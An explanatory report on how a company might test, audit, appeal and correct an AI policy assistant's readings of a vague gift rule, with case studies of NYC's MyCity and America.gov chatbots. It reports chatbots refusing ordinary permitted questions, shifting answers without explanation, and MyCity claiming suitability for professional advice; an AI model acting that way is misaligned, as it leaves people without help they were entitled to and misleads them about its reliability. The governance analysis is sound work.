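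The legal department could rule that hospitality from a supplier bidding for work is never modest, whatever it costs, and set no price limit in other cases. It could also decide a few examples, such as a £40 lunch that staff may accept and a £150 dinner with match tickets that they may not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a model could compare a new case with decided examples instead of applying an abstract definition, much as a common-law judge does. This suits a vague word like "modest", because examples of what is and isn't modest can leave fewer cases in doubt without a fixed limit.

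Each ruling should also produce test questions, each stored with the policy owner's approved answer, the facts that the answer must mention, and the date of approval. Small variations on a case are the most useful, such as the £90 dinner with a bid pending, the same dinner with no bid pending, and the same dinner from a client instead of a supplier. If the policy owner has left a point open, the approved answer is that the point is open, and an assistant that gives a confident yes fails.

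Ordinary quality measures can miss that failure. One of the Government Digital Service's (GDS) six criteria for GOV.UK Chat is "groundedness", meaning that answers strictly follow the guidance the system retrieved. An assistant could follow the gift rule word for word and still treat £90 as modest without saying that it had made a choice. Satisfaction scores won't reveal this either, because people who ask about a rule seldom know the right answer already. In a GDS survey of GOV.UK app users, 73 per cent considered the tool useful, which doesn't show that its answers were right.

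The company should withhold some test questions from the people who adjust the assistant, so that they can't tune it to the test. It should rerun the whole set several times whenever the model, the instructions or the source documents change. Even a perfect result doesn't rule out errors, because an assistant that gets 3 per cent of such questions wrong would still pass 100 of them in a row about one time in 20.

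### What a good answer contains

After the policy owner has settled the questions it can, the assistant has to show employees which ones remain open. The table shows one way to answer the question about the £90 dinner.

| Part of the answer | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| The rule, with its date | Staff may accept "modest hospitality" from suppliers (gift rule, section 4, in force since 1 March 2026) |
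| Any ruling, with its date | Hospitality from a supplier bidding for work is never modest (legal department, 2 June 2026) |
| The assistant's reading, marked as one | If this supplier isn't bidding, £90 may be modest for a business dinner. This is a reading of the rule and not a ruling |
| A serious alternative | The legal department has allowed a £40 lunch, and £90 is more than twice that, so it could reasonably say no |
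| Who can rule | The legal department. Ask before you accept |

The ruling about bidders comes before the interpretation because it could settle the question. The alternative also has to be one the policy owner might adopt, rather than a token doubt.

Layout can help readers tell the rule from the interpretation. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a trial at England's Department for Education in which a later version of the tool used different voices for different parts of an answer. An assistant could put the rule's words in a box and its own reading in plain text underneath. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a control that lets users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". For a gift rule, the alternatives should appear by default, since an employee who wants to accept a dinner invitation has an incentive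 to choose the best guess.

### The cost of hedging on clear rules

This form of answer would be absurd for a clear rule. If a company bans cash gifts and an employee asks whether she may accept £500 in cash, the tool should simply say no. Inventing an alternative reading would mislead her and might give her an excuse to accept the money.

Unnecessary hedging also wastes time. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers a month and 95 per cent of them concern clear rules. If each of those answers includes a needless alternative that takes 30 seconds to read, staff lose about 40 hours a month. The larger problem is probably that they learn to skip the alternatives, because only one in 20 matters. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that people don't read caveats, and the reason may be that those people had seen too many.

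The company can avoid most of this by having the assistant show alternatives only for clauses that its raters disputed and its policy owner left open. When the assistant is unsure whether a clause qualifies, it should decide based on the stakes. If a needless alternative costs 50p of an employee's time and a confident wrong answer costs £500 to put right, showing the alternative is worthwhile when it prevents more than one such mistake in 1,000 answers. For a question about booking a meeting room, a mistake might cost less than the time spent reading the alternative.

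### Escalation when paraphrases disagree

Any list of doubtful clauses drawn up before launch will miss some, so the assistant also needs a way to detect them during use. Willner's design for content moderation, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, does this by sending a case to the policy's writers when several paraphrases of the policy produce conflicting verdicts.

A company could apply this to the dinner by storing approved paraphrases of the gift rule. "Hospitality that is not lavish" would probably allow a £90 dinner and "inexpensive hospitality" would probably forbid it, but neither means quite the same as the rule's word, "modest". Unless the policy owner approves the paraphrases, the system may detect differences that arise only because the paraphrases changed the rule's meaning.

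The company must also decide how much disagreement between answers should trigger escalation, since models sometimes change their answers for no good reason. Suppose it asks each question in five different wordings. On a clear question, the model gives a stray verdict 2 per cent of the time. On an open question, it answers yes 60 per cent of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the results are as follows.

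| When the system escalates | Clear questions escalated | Open questions escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any verdict differs from the rest | 9.6% | 91% |
| At least two verdicts fall on each side | 0.4% | 58% |

With 5,000 clear questions a month, the strict setting would send the legal department 480 that it didn't need to see, and the looser one about 19. The looser setting would also miss more than two-fifths of the open questions. A company might use the strict setting for bribery and the looser one for travel expenses. Also running the original wording five times would help distinguish an unclear rule from an unstable model. If those verdicts vary just as much, rewriting the rule may not help much.

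The extra runs need not be too expensive. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that applies a written content policy in under a fifth of a second on a single high-end chip. They report that it is at least as accurate as much larger models. However, it labels online posts, and nobody has shown that it can handle a gift rule. They also explain that moderation suits this approach because platforms write detailed, black-and-white rules for their frontline reviewers, and only a tiny fraction of cases get slower, more careful attention.

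Office rules leave much more to judgement. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, concedes that "highly subjective categories" may not suit his company's method, which works best where people can reasonably agree on what a policy means. The concession is somewhat more credible because he co-founded the business that sells the method. dxw likewise advises that these tools cannot give answers that require judgement, context or discussion with other teams. Testing paraphrases is meant for clauses that everyone had thought were clear, so if the policy owner already knows that a question is of this kind, the assistant should skip the test and pass the question straight to a person.

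Escalation also leaves the employee waiting. The assistant should show her the rule, tell her not to accept the dinner yet, and say when she can expect a decision. If the dinner is on Thursday and the legal department takes two weeks to answer, she will probably decide for herself.

### Approval before an answer goes out

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every answer before anyone relies on it. Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, works this way. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) developed it with the charity's branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes the process. An adviser talking to a client puts a question to Caddy, which drafts a response from trusted sources such as GOV.UK. The adviser receives the draft only after a supervisor has reviewed and approved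 it.

The government's project page, *Caddy*, reports initial results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors could pass on 80 per cent of drafts unrevised, and an approved answer reached the adviser in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls and that both gains are self-reported by advisers and measured against a control group.

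These figures are encouraging, but no full evaluation appears to be public. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10 to 20 per cent or from 45 to 90. The 80 per cent is the share of answers that supervisors approved, and a supervisor can approve a mistake. Stanford Law School, describing a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, treats it as the share of correct answers. It also says that response times fell by 50 per cent, from ten minutes to four, but that is a fall of 60 per cent.

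The other 20 per cent is the strongest argument for supervisor approval, because without it one draft in five would have reached an adviser with something an expert wanted to change. Some of those changes may have been trivial, and a breakdown by seriousness would show how much harm the supervisors prevented.

Many organisations could staff approval at this speed. If reviewers spent the full four minutes on each answer, 5,000 answers a month would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. But they may not really check each answer, since four minutes leaves little time to read a long rule and look for exceptions. They would also need to be on duty when staff ask questions. It makes more sense for a company to require approval only for disputed clauses, conflicting verdicts and questions where a mistake could break the law.

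At the opposite extreme, an organisation can leave all the review to the user. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* tells staff "You are the decision-maker" and asks them to check quotes, citations and references to policies against the originals. That advice covers general tools such as Copilot Chat, for which no central team could check every answer, but it would suit only part of a policy assistant's work. An employee can confirm in a minute that the gift rule contains the words "modest hospitality", but she can't look up whether £90 is modest, because the rule gives no figure. A sensible arrangement would have her check the quotation and a reviewer check the assistant's interpretation of the rule.

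### Auditing answers by clause

Some wrong answers will get through, so somebody has to look for them afterwards. Many organisations would take a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but is surprisingly bad at finding a mistake in one clause. If a share *p* of all answers contains a particular error, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes at least one example is

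1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 0.5 per cent of questions concern one clause, and the assistant always gets that clause wrong. A random sample of 100 answers has a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.995^100) of including the error. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, an auditor needs to sample 598 answers (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995), rounded up). If she recognises the error only four times out of five, she needs 748 answers for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

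A reviewer would do much better to sort the answers by clause and check some from each. If the rulebook has 100 clauses and staff have asked about all of them, the sample would then include answers on all 100.

| Sample | Chance of including the error if the assistant always gets the clause wrong | Chance if it gets the clause wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers at random | 39% | 22% |
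| 598 answers at random | 95% | 78% |
| One answer from each clause (100 in all) | 100% | 50% |
| Five answers from each clause (500 in all) | 100% | 97% |

If reviewers still check 100 answers, sampling by clause raises the chance from 39 per cent to 100 per cent, because a rarely used clause gets the same attention as a popular one.

An auditor who samples the same number of answers about each clause needs to weight the results when she reports an overall error rate. If the assistant gets every answer about one clause in 100 wrong and the rest right, her sample shows 1 per cent of answers wrong. But if only 0.5 per cent of staff questions are about that clause, the true figure is 0.5 per cent. She has to multiply each clause's error rate by its share of the questions and add up the results.

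Sorting also depends on knowing which clause a question was about. If the search missed the annex on hospitality, the log will list only the main rule, and it will look as if nobody asked about the annex. The auditor should therefore sort by the subject of the question as well as by the passages the assistant used. She should also keep a small random sample, which may turn up questions that fit no clause. She could sample extra answers where a rule has recently changed or a mistake would have serious consequences.

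For each answer, the log should include the question, the retrieved passages, and the versions of the rule and the model. Willner also recommends storing the model's stated reason for every decision, because it helps people find which words in a policy caused a bad result. Auditors can use these reasons as clues, but they don't prove how the model reached its answer.

### What US prosecutors ask about AI

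American companies have another reason to keep records of this work. When US Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, they ask about its compliance programme, and the department publishes their questions in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The September 2024 edition added questions about AI. The department has revised the document several times since 2017, so companies should use the current edition.

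Prosecutors using the 2024 edition ask whether a company tests that its AI works as intended, and whether controls confine it to its intended purpose. They also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI, and how it enforces accountability for the AI's use. The guidance doesn't prescribe a sample size or require a person to approve each answer. A company that had asked 30 employees to judge the same cases before launch, and kept its rulings and test results, would have specific evidence to show prosecutors.

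Another question in the guidance is how quickly a company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values, which depends largely on the audit design. If a company's assistant gives 5,000 answers a month, 25 people a month get a wrong answer about the clause that draws 0.5 per cent of questions. An auditor who reads 100 random answers a month would take two and a half months on average to find the first wrong answer, by which time more than 60 people would have been misled. If she instead read one answer about each clause every month, she would find the error in the first month.

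## How people can appeal an answer and how it gets corrected

Audits uncover some wrong answers, and complaints uncover others. Suppose an employee complains that the assistant shouldn't have approved the £90 dinner. She could mean that the assistant misquoted the rule, that it chose the wrong reading of "modest", or that the rule itself is bad. A different person needs to decide each of these complaints.

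| Complaint | Example | Who can decide | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misquoted the rule | It quoted "reasonable hospitality" from an old version | The team that runs the tool | A repair to the search or the source documents |
| It chose the wrong reading | It treated £90 as modest | The policy owner | A ruling |
| The rule is bad | Suppliers shouldn't buy dinner for the staff who choose between them | Whoever can change the rule, such as the board | A new rule |

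Anyone can settle the first complaint by comparing the answer with the rule, but that doesn't settle the second, which is about the rule itself. If an engineer responds to the second by adding "treat £90 as lavish" to the assistant's instructions, the engineer has made a ruling without the authority to do so. A legal department may only confirm that the assistant read the rule correctly, which doesn't help someone who thinks the rule is wrong.

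People often can't tell which kind of complaint they have, because they see only a surprising answer. The company should take all complaints in one place and sort them itself. It should first check whether the tool quoted the rule correctly, since a misquotation may explain the other problems with the answer. An employee who thinks the rule itself is bad still has to follow it while someone considers changing it.

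### Why a feedback button is not an appeal

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions from 2023 until early 2026, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a form for star ratings. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that people asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but gave only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of which were negative.

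The city's technology office, which ran the chatbot, argued that only about 2.25 per cent of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors replied that 71 per cent of the people who gave feedback were dissatisfied. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because a business owner who believed a wrong answer had no reason to give negative feedback. The office's figure also counts everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied, while the auditors' figure leaves those people out, even though annoyed users have more reason to respond than contented ones.

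The office used the ratings to look for things to improve, which is worth doing, but submitting a rating did not entitle anyone to a reply or a different answer. The Home Office's inbox for caseworkers has the same limitation. To offer an appeal, the company has to provide four things that a rating button lacks.

Someone must have the authority to overrule the assistant, both for this employee and for everyone who asks later. The policy owner has that authority over the meaning of "modest". If the employee is challenging a ruling the policy owner has already made, someone else should hear the appeal so that the same person doesn't decide it twice.

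An appeal must also have a deadline that fits the event. If the dinner is on Thursday, a decision the following week is useless. A company might promise an answer within two working days when the event is close and within ten otherwise. It needs to tell staff what to do if a decision is late. For example, they could follow the assistant's answer on small matters but decline anything from a bidder.

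The person who decides an appeal must give reasons. Two or three sentences can be enough to cover the rule's wording, the interpretation chosen and why the alternative was rejected. The employee can then judge whether to take the matter further. The company can also publish the reasons without the employee's name, so the next person with the same question doesn't have to appeal.

Finally, an employee who appeals needs protection. Asking whether her manager's golf trip with a supplier was allowed is riskier for her than asking about her own dinner. She should be able to appeal without her manager finding out, and the company should promise not to punish appeals made in good faith.

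Handling appeals need not take much time. If staff appeal 1% of an assistant's 5,000 monthly answers and each appeal takes half an hour, the work takes 25 hours a month.

### People affected by an answer they never saw

In 2024, the MyCity chatbot told businesses that they could take workers' tips and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are generally illegal in New York. These answers could harm workers and tenants, who had little reason to use a chatbot for business owners, let alone rate its answers. A rejected tenant might have a claim against the landlord but never learn why the landlord thought the refusal was legal.

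The same can happen inside a company when a manager asks the assistant whether to refuse an expense claim and the claimant sees only the refusal. The humanities grant-holders were in this position until a judge ordered the government to disclose more documents.

People affected by a tool's answer can appeal it only if the decision-maker tells them about it. A refusal should say that a tool helped, identify the rule, and explain how to see the tool's answer and whom to ask for a review. Two sentences would be enough for a refused expense claim. A supplier that loses a contract after a rival paid for dinner is harder to help, because the company may owe the rival confidentiality. The company could let an independent person read the answer and report whether it affected the award.

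Groups should be able to complain too, because they may see patterns that one person can't. For example, a tenants' association may notice that several landlords have started giving tenants the same wrong reason for a refusal.

### Records, and the reasons people may not want them

An appeal about an answer given six months ago depends on what the company kept.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
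| The full question | Whether she mentioned that the supplier was bidding |
| The dated answer | What the assistant told her, including any warning |
| The passages retrieved | Whether the search missed the annex that defines "hospitality" |
| The model's version | Whether the answer changed because the supplier replaced the model |
| The instructions in force | Whether somebody had told the assistant to be "commercially minded" |
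| The source documents in force | Whether the rule was different at the time |

A version number is useful only if the company also keeps the old instructions and documents it refers to. The company usually can't keep an old model, because a supplier may withdraw it, so it has to store each answer rather than count on recreating it later.

The US National Archives has told federal agencies to keep records of AI use and results when they rely on them to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. An agency that follows this advice has to know which answers its staff relied on. Keeping all answers for a while is simpler than asking staff to flag the important ones.

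A full log of employees' questions can reveal who is pregnant, who has been reading the whistleblowing policy and who has received gifts from suppliers. Adidas found that staff used its tool for subjects they find awkward to raise with a lawyer. If employees believe managers read the log, some will stop asking. Others will ask about "a friend" and leave out facts that matter, so they'll get worse answers. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with policy assistants.

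The company can reduce the problem by storing names separately from conversations. Software could then send a correction to the right accounts without showing anyone the list, and a small team outside line management could match a name to a conversation when an employee appeals. Deleting the names after a fixed period protects privacy further, but the company can't warn people it can no longer identify. The period should therefore depend on how long a wrong answer can do harm, which is longer for an answer about a pension than for one about a business dinner. Employees who can save their own copies of conversations will have a record regardless of the period the company chooses.

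The company can't promise complete secrecy, because a court or regulator may demand the logs. According to Mondaq, an existing legal duty to preserve evidence can apply to a chatbot conversation, and the company must then suspend its usual deletion.

Lawyers may worry about legal privilege, which generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. An employee's conversation with an assistant may not qualify because no lawyer took part, even if the legal department owns the tool. An opponent in a lawsuit might then read what the employee told the assistant, such as what a supplier wanted in return for buying dinner.

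It seems best for the company to treat questions, answers and rulings as ordinary business records, and to keep its lawyers' advice about the company's legal exposure in a separate file. Without logs, nobody could appeal effectively. If the company ran the tool through its lawyers to try to bring every conversation under privilege, that privilege would normally belong to the company, which could then stop the employee from using the log in her own defence.

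### Correcting the answer about the £90 dinner

Suppose the employee appeals, and the legal department rules that "modest" means no more than £50 a head. The logs show that 340 people have asked about the clause since the launch. For 120 of them, the assistant either stated a higher limit or approved something that cost more than that. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Each of the 120 should get a message saying what the assistant told them, what the limit is and when it takes effect. A banner announcing that the assistant has improved would not give them this information. The other 220 need a shorter message. The assistant gave some of them a figure below £50, so they may have turned down a lunch they could have accepted. It told others that the point was unclear, and they now have an answer. The company should also tell all staff, because people pass answers on to colleagues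 who never asked.

**People who relied on the answer.** The logs record what people asked but not what they did next, so the company has to ask them. It should promise protection first, or it may hear that nobody went to any dinners. Suppose the replies and the register of gifts give this picture of the 120:

| What they did | People | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted nothing above £50 | 70 | Sends the notice only |
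| Accepted more, after giving the assistant the relevant facts | 33 | Takes no disciplinary action |
| Accepted more, but hadn't mentioned that the supplier was bidding | 5 | Investigates |
| Had accepted an invitation for a later date | 12 | Lets them withdraw, pay the difference or ask for an exception |

The 33 asked while the meaning of "modest" was still open, and the company can't reasonably punish them for failing to predict its ruling. Their protection ends when the notice reaches them, so they can't cite the old answer for a dinner next month. The company can forgive only breaches of its own rule, not breaches of bribery law. The investigator should check whether the assistant asked the five about bids, because it counts in their favour if it didn't.

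A sensible test for reopening a past decision is whether the right reading of the rule could change the outcome for someone who still bears the consequences. Suppose three other employees received warnings for accepting £40 lunches because the assistant had told their managers that the limit was £30. Under the ruling, they did nothing wrong. The company should withdraw the warnings without waiting for them to appeal, because they may never have seen the assistant's answer and so wouldn't know to do so. Someone who wasn't at the dinners should also review any contracts won by the five bidders. By the same test, the company can leave the 33 dinners alone.

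The legal department should write the £50 limit into the rule itself, date the change and archive the old wording. It should also specify whether the limit includes tax and drinks, to prevent further disputes. Adding the figure only to the assistant's instructions would be quicker, but anyone who read the rule would still see "modest", and a later edit to the instructions could remove the limit without anyone noticing.

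The company should search its templates, saved replies and intranet pages for sentences copied from the 120 wrong answers. Copies in folders that the assistant searches are the most urgent to fix, because the assistant could pick up the old figure again. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, so somebody should also run the dinner question through the assistant's own search software and read every document it ranks highly. No search will reach private messages or people's memories, which is another reason to tell all staff.

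After that clean-up, the company can put all 340 logged questions to the assistant again. If every answer is right, the error rate on questions of this kind is probably below 0.9 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/340), the usual 95 per cent limit). The test should also include new questions and some about related rules, such as hospitality from clients, in case the assistant now wrongly applies the £50 limit to them. Repeating the test a month later would catch a template that somebody missed.

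Software can send the notices, so most of the work is handling the cases of the 50 people who accepted more than £50 or were about to. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 17 hours. That much work would be excessive for a wrong answer about booking a meeting room, but it might not be enough for one about parental leave, because the company might also have to give people the leave they missed.

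### What New York City did about MyCity

The MyCity chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported its errors on 29 March 2024. Besides the answers on tips and vouchers, it told shops that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes the city's first response to reported errors in the chatbot. Mayor Eric Adams said he had given the article about the errors to the team and told them to fix the problems. The city kept the chatbot running and changed the warning on its page without announcing the change. In the new warning, the city called the tool "a beta product" and told people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether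 it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

A tenants' lawyer had asked the city's AI tool whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, and it said no. Reporters then asked it the same question twice, in the same words, and both answers differed drastically from the one the lawyer had received. They suspected that the city was changing the tool. But a language model's answers can also vary by chance, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the city had corrected the answer.

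*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. Narrowing the scope can prevent harm, but the 2025 audit found that the chatbot also turned away questions it should have answered. When the auditors asked about a restaurant's rubbish, it said it only knew about city government topics, but it answered in detail when they repeated the question. It gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered in detail about a "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that such differences could most affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

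The technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The New York City Comptroller found that the office had used a count of recorded prompts instead of all the questions people asked. Using all the questions would have given rates between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. Even those rates depend on the office's own judgement of which answers were right. Its reports for that month recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors easily found some. The auditors recommended structured testing for such faults. The office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

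Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and proposed closing it to save about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* reproduces the replacement notice, which says the "beta test has ended" and directs visitors to the city's main website.

The city's public notice gave the chatbot's poor performance and high cost as reasons for closing it, but didn't mention any wrong answers. The city doesn't appear to have told past users which answers were wrong or looked for workers and tenants who were harmed by them. Closing the chatbot prevented new errors, but a business owner who was wrongly informed in 2024 that he could keep part of his staff's tips might still be doing so.

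The public may also not have the documents that would show who was supposed to check the answers. According to Hoodline's *Mamdani’s Open-Gov Talk Hits a Wall as City Sits on AI Secrets* (2026), the city was still withholding the chatbot's contracts in March, more than two years after NBC New York requested them. The article is an AI-assisted rewrite of NBC's report, so it is weak evidence for the details.

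### What happened to America.gov's answers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information and services that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. At first it answered, citing the National Archives, that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which contradicts Trump's claims. It began refusing to answer the question while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to an Associated Press report relayed in TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. It also stopped answering questions about whether Trump had been impeached.

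The next day, different people got different results. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused her question at about 9:15 in the morning because it did not provide "political commentary". A colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. By the time she published her article that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those at the launch.

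Reports of the chatbot's answers on inflation conflict in the same way. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a news-agency account, reports that the chatbot was still rejecting Trump's claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Biden. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that the chatbot refused to answer a CNN journalist who asked about inflation that day.

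The New Republic's headline presents deliberate reprogramming as a fact, but nobody has confirmed it. Experts who spoke to Lotz said officials may have changed the instructions, the questions may be so close to the limit of what the models treat as political that the replies vary by chance, or Gemini and Grok may handle them differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, which could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but answers from the launch would have expired long before the next afternoon. A single permanent change to the instructions doesn't fit the evidence well either, because the original answers came back.

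The government could have settled the matter by publishing a dated list of changes. According to NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, the White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to give accurate information. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the limits on the chatbot's answers. By the end of September, the public hadn't learned whether anyone had changed the instructions, or whether the government regarded the answers or the refusals as the mistake.

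A refusal is also hard to appeal, because the tool hasn't misquoted or misread a rule. The complaint is about what the operator allows the tool to discuss, so it should go to whoever sets those limits. The limits affected more than election history. When one user asked how many people would lose access to Medicaid and other services because of Trump's 2025 budget law, the chatbot first cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to answer. The question was about the law's overall effects, so the refusal doesn't show that anyone failed to get help with their own benefits. But the government plans a version for early 2027 that will let people complete applications and renewals. If that version changes its answers without explanation, someone could miss coverage and have no record of why.

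### Three legal duties and what they leave out

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI (full wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, which covers areas such as recruitment, public benefits and asylum. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article doesn't entitle her to a new decision. According to AlgoSoc, the right matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already entitle her to an explanation.

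The date this right takes effect is open to interpretation. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so its original date seems to stand. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that no system is "high-risk" for this purpose until December 2027, and a person seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III already lists the systems.

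Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might cover a tool whose answers a caseworker nearly always follows. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in a 2025 act that permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to contest them.

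In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. This is one of the memo's minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. The memo doesn't apply to private companies.

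A tool that only answers questions may fall outside all three. When the assistant approves the £90 dinner, the company hasn't made a decision about the employee, who decides for herself whether to go. Gift rules also aren't among the areas listed in Annex III. If the company later disciplines her, a manager makes that decision, probably based on the dinner rather than the assistant's answer. Article 22 doesn't apply because a person decided, and Article 86 is unlikely to help because the assistant's output wasn't the basis for the decision. America.gov's answers about elections likewise aren't decisions about the person who asks. The law is more likely to apply if an assistant tells an HR officer that someone doesn't qualify for leave and the officer refuses the request without checking further. Even then, it depends on how far the officer relied on the tool and whether the system counts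 as high-risk.

New York City has proposed a rule that would apply whether or not an automated system has made a decision. According to Sundaram (2026), *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, businesses would have to disclose when they use automated customer service and let customers talk to a person instead. The systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information. The city published the proposal on 20 October 2026, so it isn't yet in force. The rule would cover customers but not an employee asking about a gift, and reaching a person would do little for customers if that person couldn't change the answer.
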